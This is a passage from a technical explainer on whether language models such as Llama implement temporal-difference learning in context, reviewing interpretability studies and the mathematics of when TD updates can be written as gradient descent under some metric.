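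TD can also learn about a process that has no rewards. The successor representation is a table M in which M(s, s′) is the expected discounted number of visits to s′ when starting from s. Each column is an ordinary value function, for a reward of 1 on leaving s′ and 0 elsewhere. On the one-way ring with γ = 0.9, the column for state 1 is 3.69, 2.99 and 3.32, the same as the true values computed earlier for that reward. TD can learn all the columns at once from the error

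δ = 1ₛ + γM(s′, ·) − M(s, ·),

where M(s, ·) is the row for the current state, s′ is now the next state, and 1ₛ is a list with 1 in the entry for s and 0 elsewhere.

In the third task, Llama read a sequence of 401 object names generated by a random walk on a graph of 15 objects. The graph has three communities of five, each with two bottleneck objects that link it to the other communities. Every object has four neighbours, so no predictor can exceed 25% accuracy on the next object. Llama came close to this limit after about 100 transitions. Plots of its activations gradually came to resemble a plot of the successor representation, and from about block 20 a linear decoder could identify the bottleneck objects.

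A model could also learn the graph by counting transitions, so Demircan and colleagues compared Llama's features with two learners. One learned the successor representation by TD. The other counted transitions to estimate the probability of each move, and its error signal was surprise, which is higher for moves it had estimated to be less likely.

| Learner | Correlation with its table | Correlation with its error signal |
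|---|---|---|
| TD, successor representation | 0.62 | 0.60 |
| Transition counts | 0.49 | 0.18 |

The researchers then switched off the feature that best matched the TD error, in block 64. Llama's accuracy fell from 24.3% to 18.9%, and the communities became distorted in the next block. The match with the successor representation weakened in later blocks. But the correlation with the TD error soon recovered, so Llama must have another source for that signal.

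### What a marker for the current object explains

The comparison of the two tables favours the successor representation for a reason unrelated to TD. An object's column in the successor representation has its highest entry when the walk is at that object, but the same entry in the table of transition probabilities is zero because the walk never stays in place.

Suppose a feature is 1 when a particular non-bottleneck object is the current one and 0 otherwise. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Demircan and colleagues used, this feature has a correlation of 0.58 with the object's column of the exact successor representation. Its correlation with the object's column of transition probabilities is −0.16. These numbers are not directly comparable with the published correlations, which use tables that were still being learned during the walk. But any language model doing this task has to represent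 the current object, and that alone can produce a substantial match with the successor representation.

The error signals have a similar imbalance, because the TD error contains 1ₛ, which marks the object the walk is leaving, and the surprise signal does not. Until the TD estimates settle, a marker for that object will also correlate with the TD error.

Researchers disagree about the same kind of evidence in a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, gave the model random walks on a 4×4 grid of unrelated words. With enough context, the average activations for the words formed a grid.

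In *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, Arditi (2026) explains this with two kinds of attention heads. Previous-token heads copy information about each token into the token after it. Induction heads use that information to find what followed earlier occurrences of the current token. In a random walk on a grid, any word that followed the current word earlier is a valid next step. The intact model gave valid next words a total probability of about 0.90. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads cut this to about 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads cut it to about 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads left it near 0.85.

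Previous-token heads may also produce the grid arrangement, because they mix each word's vector with those of its neighbours. Arditi gave 16 words random vectors, added to each vector the average of its neighbours' vectors, and obtained a clear grid in a two-dimensional plot.

The successor representation has nearly the same geometry. One round of neighbour mixing multiplies the vectors by I + P, where P is the matrix of transition probabilities, while the successor representation is I + γP + γ²P² + …. On Demircan's graph, where every object has four neighbours, these matrices have the same eigenvectors in the same order of importance, so a plot of the leading directions looks similar for both. After one round of mixing, the marker from the earlier example would correlate at 0.87 with the successor representation and 0.27 with the transition probabilities, even without any TD learning.

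Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, argue that induction circuits are only part of the explanation. They interleaved walks on a grid and a ring, and found that Llama-3.1-8B represented both layouts at once, in separate directions. When they inserted a late-layer activation from a prompt about one graph into a prompt about the other, the preference for the first graph's neighbours transferred almost fully, and predictions rose even for links absent from the second prompt. They conclude that the model infers the graph's structure and also copies transitions. Neither mechanism requires a TD error.

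Demircan and colleagues asked whether induction heads could produce their TD-like features. A follow-up by Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, studied sequences in which the next token depends on the wider context. They found heads that gather information about preceding tokens, which helps later induction heads attend to the right earlier occurrence. Switching off the induction heads reduced two of three Qwen2.5 models to chance performance. This account also contains no TD error, but the sequences had no rewards, so it is more relevant to the graph task than to the other two.

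### The same error can lead to different updates

Even a perfect match with the TD error would not show that Llama runs TD. The residual gradient method uses the same error for each transition, but its update is different and always descends a loss.

A planner can produce similar errors too. In the two-step task, suppose Left leads to Apple, where the best action pays 9, and Right leads to Orange, where it pays 6. With γ = 0.99, Left is worth 8.91 and Right 5.94. If the transitions then swap, the first move to Left causes a prediction error of 5.94 − 8.91 = −2.97 for both a Q-learner and a planner. A Q-learner with a step size of 0.1 lowers its estimate for Left to 8.61, so its next error is still −2.67. A planner corrects its map at once, and its next error is zero. The jump at the swap therefore fits both, and only the errors on later visits can separate them. (The original two-step task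 in psychology used random transitions to tell planning from learning by trial and error. In this version, they are deterministic.)

The interventions are stronger evidence than the correlations because they show that later computation depends on the features, but they do not show how. For example, Llama might use a signal that means "worse than expected" to avoid repeating an action, without adding a fraction of that signal to any stored estimate.

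Wang and colleagues could check the update in the linear transformers' learned weights, but Demircan and colleagues acknowledge that they have not traced the circuit that computes TD errors and Q-values in Llama. They also note that Q-learning does not match Llama's behaviour perfectly, and suggest adding a preference for repetition to the Q-learning model. Each autoencoder is specific to one task, so the matching features found in the three tasks may not belong to a single mechanism.

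Standard autoencoders may also be poorly suited to this search. *Priors in Time* (Lubana et al., 2026) reports that they have trouble separating information that changes slowly over a text from new information. A search for TD needs this separation because a value estimate should persist from token to token, while a TD error should appear when something unexpected happens.

### Other language models

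The conference version of Demircan's paper repeats most of the analyses on Gemma-2-27B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The grid and graph results closely resemble those for Llama. In the two-step task, both models performed worse than Llama, and Q-learning predicted their choices less well, but their features correlated with TD errors about as strongly as Llama's did. A model can therefore have TD-like features without learning the task well. The published replications cover behaviour, correlations and decoding, but not the effects of switching features off.

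Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for TD errors in Qwen models trained on reasoning problems with reinforcement learning. They defined the value of a partial solution as the model's chance of reaching the correct answer from there, and estimated it by letting the model finish the solution several times. Apart from discounting, a paragraph's TD error is how much it changes that chance. A small network could predict this error from less than 1% of the numbers in the model's hidden state. They call these numbers "dopamine neurons", after brain cells that signal unexpected rewards.

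The predictor was trained and tested only on paragraphs that changed the value by more than 0.3, so the result may not extend to ordinary steps. Still, using the signal to choose among four candidate continuations gave an average accuracy of 72.3% on a mathematics benchmark across three models, compared with 66.1% for random choice.

Xu and colleagues also found that zeroing "value neurons" in early layers stopped dopamine neurons in later layers from predicting TD errors. They call their interventions preliminary, partly because the chosen neurons may overlap with those with unusually large activations. Their experiments show that a model can represent whether a reasoning step helped, but do not test whether the model uses this signal to update a value estimate.

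### Measuring the update

To show that a language model's update is not a gradient, researchers would have to measure how the update responds to a change in the estimates. They would first need decoders that read the model's implicit estimate for each state from its activations. They would also need to check that writing a different estimate into those activations changes the model's predictions. Otherwise the decoders may be reading something the model does not use.

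The one-way ring of three states would be a good test. After the model has read some transitions, researchers could raise its estimate for state 2 by a small amount, let it read another lap, and record how the update for state 1 changes. They could then raise the estimate for state 1 and record the change in the update for state 2. With γ = 0.9 and a step size of 1, the known rules predict these changes per unit of increase:

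| Rule | Effect of state 2's estimate on state 1's update | Effect of state 1's estimate on state 2's update |
|---|---|---|
| TD | 0.3 | 0 |
| Residual gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Regression on observed returns | 0 | 0 |

Unequal effects would mean the update is not the gradient of any function of the decoded estimates. A model that recalculates every value from a map would overwrite the change, so the intervention would have no lasting effect.

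Decoders may read different states on different scales, which would distort a comparison of two effects. Multiplying the effects around the ring avoids this, because changing the scales does not change the product. If the update were a gradient, the products in the two directions would be equal. For TD, the product of the effects of state 2 on state 1, state 3 on state 2 and state 1 on state 3 is 0.027, and the product in the opposite direction is 0.

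Demircan's graph task could not show that Llama's update rule is not the gradient of any loss, even if Llama ran exact TD. Each object has four neighbours and the walk chooses evenly among them, so the chain is reversible and the mean TD update follows the gradient of a loss. The two-step task is more suitable because the estimates at Apple and Orange affect the updates for the first choice, but not the other way round. However, it has no cycle, so the check that uses products around a cycle can't be applied.

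## Which losses can be assigned to a TD-like update

The symmetry test, which TD fails on the one-way ring, assumes the ordinary distance between weights, but the direction of steepest descent depends on how we measure distance. *On the choice of metric in gradient-based theories of brain function* (Surace, Pfister and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a mountaineer who plans the steepest route by drawing a line at right angles to the contour lines of a map. On a sheared map of the same mountain, this method gives a different route.

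A metric is a symmetric positive definite matrix M that gives a step d the squared length dᵀMd. Among short steps of equal length, the one that lowers a loss L the most points along −M⁻¹∇L. Following this direction is called natural gradient descent, and ordinary gradient descent is the case M = I. If we can choose M, there are more losses that TD could be descending. But the more freely we can choose M, the less we learn from the existence of such a loss.

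### A fixed metric

Suppose M is the same at all weights. As before, let e be the gap between the weights and the TD fixed point, so that the mean update is −Ae. This is natural gradient descent on L if ∇L = MAe. The matrix of second derivatives of L is then MA, so MA must be symmetric. Such an L exists for a task exactly when some positive definite M makes MA symmetric.

Such an M exists if and only if A is diagonalisable with real eigenvalues, which means that it has a full set of real eigenvectors. If MA is symmetric, so is

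M^(−½) (MA) M^(−½) = M^(½) A M^(−½).

The right-hand side is A in different coordinates. A symmetric matrix has real eigenvalues and a full set of eigenvectors, so A has them too.

For the converse, let the columns of V be the eigenvectors of A, with eigenvalues λᵢ, and write the gap e in the coordinates c = V⁻¹e. Each mean update multiplies cᵢ by 1 − αλᵢ, so in these coordinates TD is ordinary gradient descent on ½ Σ λᵢcᵢ². If we measure distance by the length of c, which corresponds to M = V⁻ᵀV⁻¹, TD is steepest descent on that loss.

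Renger and Schindler (2021), in *Gradient flows for bounded linear evolution equations*, prove this criterion for linear systems in general, including some infinite-dimensional ones. Dietert (2014), in *Characterisation of gradient flows on finite state Markov chains*, had already proved it for the equation that describes how a Markov chain's state probabilities change over time. He also showed that if the loss must be the relative entropy, a measure of how far the probabilities are from their long-run values, the chain must be reversible. Restricting the loss or the metric therefore imposes a symmetry condition again, much as it does for TD.

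The one-way ring fails the criterion because A has a complex pair of eigenvalues. Tasks without cycles can pass. Suppose state 1 leads to state 2 half the time and otherwise ends the episode, while state 2 always ends it. With one weight per state, γ = 0.9 and visits counted per episode, the mean update changes the two gaps by −α(e₁ − 0.45e₂) and −0.5αe₂. The gap at state 2 affects the update at state 1 but not the other way round, so A is asymmetric. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 0.5, and the coordinates are c₁ = e₁ − 0.9e₂ and c₂ = e₂. TD is therefore steepest descent on

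½(e₁ − 0.9e₂)² + ¼e₂²

if a step d has squared length (d₁ − 0.9d₂)² + d₂².

| Task (one weight per state, γ = 0.9) | Eigenvalues of A | Gradient under the ordinary distance | Gradient under some fixed metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair random walk on the three-state ring | 0.033, 0.483, 0.483 | Yes | Yes |
| State 1 leads to state 2 half the time | 1, 0.5 | No | Yes |
| State 1 always leads to state 2 | 1, 1 (only one eigenvector) | No | No |
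| Irreversible chain adapted from Renger and Schindler | 0.033, 0.258, 0.483 | No | Yes |
| One-way ring | 0.033, 0.483 ± 0.260i | No | No |

The second and third tasks differ only in the probability p that state 1 leads to state 2. In general, c₁ = e₁ − (0.9p/(1 − p))e₂. The factor 0.9p/(1 − p) is 0.9 at p = ½ and 89.1 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 1. A tiny change in the task can therefore determine whether a loss exists while hardly changing what TD does.

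The metric also depends on the task. For MA to be symmetric, the ratio of M's (1, 2) entry to its (1, 1) entry must be −0.9 at p = ½ but −0.3 at p = ¼, so no single metric works for both values of p. A transformer that runs TD uses the same parameters for both prompts.

In the chain adapted from Renger and Schindler, state 1 stays put half the time and otherwise moves to 2 or 3 with equal probability. State 2 moves to 3 with probability ¾ and otherwise stays put. State 3 moves to 1 or 2 with equal probability. Because state 2 never moves directly to state 1, the products of effects around the cycle differ in the two directions. Comparing these products was the test suggested for language models, where each decoded estimate may have its own scale. Separate scales amount to a diagonal metric. In this chain, the update is not the gradient of a loss under any diagonal metric, but it is under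 a metric that mixes the estimates. Unequal products would therefore rule out fewer losses than the ring example suggests. Ruling out every fixed metric would require measuring enough of the update to compute its eigenvalues.

Renger and Schindler acknowledge that the loss they construct may seem unnatural, and they claim only that it exists.

### A metric that varies with the weights

If M can differ from one set of weights to another, any update that steadily lowers a loss qualifies. A Lyapunov function is a quantity that falls along every path of a system until it comes to rest. Bárta, Chill and Fašangová proved in *Every ordinary differential equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system* (2012) that a system with such a function L follows the natural gradient of L for some metric, except where the system is at rest.

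Shoji, Suzuki and Kozachkov (2024), in *Is All Learning (Natural) Gradient Descent?*, give a short construction. Let g be the update at some point and y = −∇L. The update lowers L if yᵀg is positive. In that case, define

M = yyᵀ/(yᵀg) + Σ uᵢuᵢᵀ,

where the vectors uᵢ span all directions perpendicular to g. Multiplying M by g removes every uᵢ term and leaves y, so Mg = y and g = −M⁻¹∇L. M is also positive definite. For a nonzero x, xᵀMx could be zero only if x were perpendicular to every uᵢ and to y. The first condition makes x a multiple of g, and the second then contradicts yᵀg > 0. Shoji and colleagues prove that every valid metric has this form. There are many of them, since the uᵢ can be any such set.

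The result also holds for discrete updates with small enough steps, and for losses that sometimes rise, provided the loss is always lower m steps later. In that case, L is replaced by the average of the loss over the next m steps, which falls at every step. In the chain-of-thought example where the MSPBE rose for about 320 tokens, its average over a window of 1,300 tokens would fall throughout. But this average is a different loss from the MSPBE, and its value at the current weights depends on the weights TD will produce next.

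Shoji and colleagues take their results to support the idea that the gradient is fundamental to all learning. However, their theorem assumes a loss that the update already decreases, then rewrites the update in terms of that loss's gradient. Without a restriction on the loss, the theorem also applies to updates that diverge, as in the two-state example where TD descends a multiple of −w².

### Why the metric breaks at the fixed point

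On the one-way ring, TD always lowers ½|e|², half the squared distance to the fixed point, so the construction gives a metric everywhere except at the fixed point. This metric must map Ae to e. At the gap (t, 0, 0), it must map (0.333, 0, −0.3) to (1, 0, 0), and at the gap (0, 0, t), it must map (0, −0.3, 0.333) to (0, 0, 1).

No symmetric M can do both. If M were symmetric, the inner product of (0, −0.3, 0.333) with M(0.333, 0, −0.3) would equal the inner product of (0.333, 0, −0.3) with M(0, −0.3, 0.333), but the first would have to be 0 and the second −0.3. Since t can be as small as we like, the metric has no single limit at the fixed point.

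Choosing a different loss L does not help if M is continuous at the fixed point. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of L there. At a gap e = tu, with t small, the requirement MAe = ∇L becomes tM(tu)Au = tHu plus terms that shrink faster than t. Dividing by t and letting t go to zero gives M(0)Au = Hu for every direction u, so M(0)A equals H and is therefore symmetric. By the fixed-metric proof, A then has only real eigenvalues, but the ring's A has non-real ones.

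Bárta proves the same for nonlinear systems in *Every evolution equation with a strict Lyapunov function is a gradient system*. If the linearised update at a rest point is invertible and has a complex eigenvalue, no twice-differentiable Lyapunov function has a continuous metric around that point. He notes that paths that spiral into a rest point typically cause this problem. The task in which state 1 always leads to state 2 also has no continuous metric, even though its eigenvalues are real. Renger and Schindler's theorem implies that for linear TD, a smoothly varying metric covers exactly the same tasks as a fixed one.

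Even on tasks that pass, many losses that the update lowers have no smooth metric under which the update is their gradient flow. *Characterisation of gradient flows for a given functional* (Brooks and Maas, 2022) gives the conditions for a loss with a single, non-degenerate minimum. The update must vanish at the minimum and lower the loss everywhere else, and its linearisation must be symmetric and positive under the inner product that H defines. For linear TD, the last condition requires HA to be symmetric and positive definite. In the task where state 1 leads to state 2 half the time, small steps always reduce the squared distance to the fixed point. But the squared distance fails the condition, because its H is a multiple of the identity and A is asymmetric, which makes HA asymmetric. The quadratics that pass have the form a(e₁ − 0.9e₂)² + be₂², with any positive a and b.

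The break matters even for a network that stops before the fixed point and never encounters it, because on the ring the required metric depends on the direction of the gap, however small the gap is. When the errors consist only of differences between the estimates, the TD step points about 28° away from the straight line to the fixed point. By Shoji and colleagues' formula, the least distorted metric that makes this step the steepest descent of the squared distance has a largest eigenvalue 2.8 times its smallest. As the errors rotate, that metric has to rotate with them.

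### Many losses fall at once

If linear TD converges, there is a systematic way to find losses that it lowers. Choose any symmetric positive definite matrix Q and solve the Lyapunov equation

AᵀX + XA = Q.

When every eigenvalue of A has a positive real part, the equation has exactly one solution X, and X is positive definite. For very small steps, the loss eᵀXe falls at the rate eᵀQe, so it equals the total eᵀQe accumulated on the way to the fixed point. Shoji and colleagues used Q = I in their numerical experiment on an asymmetric linear system, but any other positive definite Q would have worked.

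With three weights, Q has six adjustable entries, which leaves five choices apart from the overall scale. Every quadratic loss that TD lowers from all starting points arises in this way, and TD also does this for some non-quadratic losses.

On the one-way ring with one-hot features, Q = A + Aᵀ gives X = I, so the loss is the squared distance. Q = I gives a loss that multiplies the squared length of the shared part of the error by 15 and that of the differences by about 1.03. The two losses disagree about which estimates are better:

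| Gap from the fixed point | Squared distance (Q = A + Aᵀ) | Loss for Q = I |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 11.25 |
| (1, −1, 0) | 2 | 2.07 |

TD lowers both losses from every starting point, so its updates give no reason to prefer one over the other. On this ring, small TD steps also lower the value error, the Bellman error, and the quadratic for which, according to Liu and Olshevsky, the TD update is a gradient splitting.

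Some of those losses rose when the states had the features (1, 0), (0, 10) and (0, 0). But with those features, state 3's estimate is always zero, so errors can no longer travel around the ring. A's eigenvalues are ⅓ and 33.3, and the task passes the fixed-metric test. TD is steepest descent on any loss of the form a(e₁ + e₂/11)² + be₂² with positive a and b, under a metric that depends on the loss. We could therefore say that TD minimises a loss on this task, though not one that anyone intended it to minimise.

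Requiring the same formula on every task narrows the choice of loss. The squared distance to the fixed point meets this requirement when the data is on-policy, but its definition already includes the point TD converges to. Any rule that moves steadily closer to its own fixed point minimises the distance to it, so this loss doesn't explain why TD converges to those weights. The MSPBE is defined without reference to TD's path, but TD doesn't always lower it.

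### Gradient descent with an unknown preconditioner

Ordinary learning rules have a similar ambiguity. Surace and colleagues consider the loss (x − 1)² for a positive quantity x. Starting from x = 2, gradient descent on x reaches 1.61 after a quarter of a unit of time. Gradient descent on √x brings x to 1.07 in the same time. Both procedures reduce the same loss but use different metrics. Surace and colleagues therefore argue that the hypothesis that the brain follows a gradient predicts little unless something else determines the metric.

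Conversely, the update does not determine the loss. In the regression prompt from the beginning, the inputs are (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the second derivatives of the squared error form the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). If the second weight has a step size ten times smaller than the first, the update's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0.1, 0.1). This matrix fails the symmetry test, although the rule is plain gradient descent with two step sizes. Its eigenvalues are about 2.05 and 0.05, so the update is steepest descent on a quadratic under some fixed metric. An observer who did not know the step sizes could also describe it as steepest descent on other quadratics under other metrics.

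Gradient descent with momentum, in which each step carries over part of the previous one, can spiral around a minimum. The weights and their velocity then have no continuous metric around the rest point, for the reason Bárta gives. We can still identify the loss the method minimises from how the rule was built, rather than from the shape of its path, because the programmer puts the gradient of that loss into the rule. Applying this approach to TD gives the frozen-target loss, which changes at every step.

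TD therefore differs from gradient descent in degree. Both have a family of falling quadratics whose size depends only on the number of weights. But gradient descent with a fixed preconditioner has one metric that works for every prompt, while TD needs different metrics for p = ½ and p = ¼, and none works on the ring. One could therefore test a trained network by measuring its update matrix A on many prompts and looking for a single M that makes MA symmetric on all of them. The test would be less informative if the network's preconditioner depended on the prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues' deeper regression networks raise this possibility, since their behaviour matched a variant of gradient descent that also transforms the inputs at each step.

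### What three layers can minimise

All these losses have their minimum at the fixed point, but a three-layer transformer takes only three steps, and even more losses fit such a short path. Shoji and colleagues mention that the time variable in their theorem could stand for the layers of a network, in which case the theorem would also cover in-context learning.

Take the one-way ring with the single feature (1, 2, 3), a reward of 1 on leaving state 1, and a step size of 0.1. Starting from w = 0, three mean updates lead to w = 0.087. The MSPBE falls from 0.024 to 0.010, and the value error falls from 11.19 to 10.09. Their minima are far apart, so three layers don't reveal which of them the network is heading for, or whether it would stop at either. (With one layer, even the choice between TD and reward regression is open.)

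If the layers share their parameters, researchers can settle this by running the same layer more times or by reading the update rule from the parameters. If each layer has its own parameters, there is no fourth step to run, and the loss has to account for three particular changes that may not follow one rule.

A shallow network can also compute a different quantity exactly. In the set-up of Wang, Chandra and Zhang's proof, for example, three TD layers return the expected discounted reward over the next three steps. On the ring with a reward at state 1, these values are 1, 0.81 and 0.9. They minimise a simple loss, the squared error against three-step returns, although the layers don't reach them by following that loss's gradient.

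### Low loss without a gradient

An update rule that is not the gradient of any function can still do well on a specified loss. *Curl Descent* (Ninou, Kadmon and Cayco-Gajic, 2025) studies networks in which some weights follow the gradient of the loss downhill while others follow it uphill, because synapses in the brain can respond to the same signals with opposite changes. The combined update of a network with both kinds of weight is not the gradient of any function.

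In their smallest example, a model multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and should learn weights whose product is a target s. With s = 1, the loss is ½(1 − w₁w₂)². Gradient descent changes w₁ at the rate w₂(1 − w₁w₂) and w₂ at the rate w₁(1 − w₁w₂). If we reverse the sign of the second rate, w₁² + w₂² stays constant, so the weights move along a circle. The circle contains a solution only if w₁² + w₂² is at least 2.

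When the weights start at (2, 0.4), which is nearly correct, the loss first rises from 0.02 to 4.74, then falls to zero as the weights reach a solution on the other side of the circle. When they start at (0.5, 0.5), they circle forever, and the loss swings between 0.28 and 0.78. No function can keep falling along a path that returns to its start, so this rule fails even the test that allows a varying metric. Averaging over a window doesn't help, because the average repeats too. Ninou and colleagues point out that Shoji and colleagues' condition does not hold here. Linear TD with on-policy data cannot circle forever like this, because the eigenvalues of A have positive real parts.

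In larger linear networks, the result depended on which weights had the reversed rule. With enough reversals in the weights from the inputs to the hidden layer, learning became chaotic and the error stayed high, although networks with many more hidden units than inputs tolerated them. Reversals in the weights to the output could make the original solutions unstable, but the networks often found other solutions with low error. Ninou and colleagues suspect that having only one output made these easier to find.

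They also trained nonlinear networks with 100 inputs and ten hidden units. Reversing the rule for just one of the 1,010 weights made learning faster than gradient descent, and some advantage remained when the rule was reversed for up to half of the output weights. They suggest temporary rises in the loss help the weights escape saddle points, where gradient descent slows down. These were small networks learning to imitate other random networks, so the speed-up may not carry over to practical tasks.
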